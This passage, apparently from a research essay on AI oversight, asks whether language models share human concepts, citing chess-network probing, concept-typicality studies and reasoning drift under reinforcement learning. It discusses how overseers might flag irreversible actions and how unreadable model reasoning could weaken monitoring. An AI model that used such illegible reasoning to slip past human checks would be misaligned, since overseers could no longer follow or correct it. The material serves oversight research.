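An overseer could train a word for irreversibility on actions that engineers had tried to undo, then use it in the instruction "ask before any such action". As with a probe, the trained word might track what people believe about the training cases instead of what is true. Coining a word without training it would probably not work. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word in a sentence with a recent human coinage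 nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

### Is chess a special case?

In chess, the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every plan serves the same goal, so AlphaZero could discover ideas by trial and error alone. A language model learns from human text, so it is much more likely to use human concepts. But people have studied chess for centuries, and if their vocabulary still has gaps there, it probably has more in newer fields such as cloud storage.

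*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models broadly agreed with people about which items belonged together, but missed finer distinctions, such as how typical an item is of its category. This is reassuring for ordinary deletions, but less so for destroying an encryption key, which is a very atypical way to delete a file.

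Researchers who examine features extracted from networks also find many that don't fit human categories, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). This mismatch can be hard to notice when a language model labels the features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the labeler may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise as a concept.

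A network's layers may also differ in how closely they match human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network with the same type of architecture as a language model. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which do more to determine the move. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers drop information they no longer need, or store it in a form their method can't detect.

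Besides training on human text, developers train many current models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This rewards whatever works, as self-play did for AlphaZero. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that this reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary language, and links the drift to new kinds of reasoning task. Earlier studies had found passages in leading models' reasoning that people could not follow.

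A model's strange wording might be private shorthand for familiar ideas rather than a sign of strange concepts. To check, researchers could test whether people can learn to predict when the model will use a particular odd expression. If people can, an overseer could add the expression's meaning to the list of irreversibility criteria.
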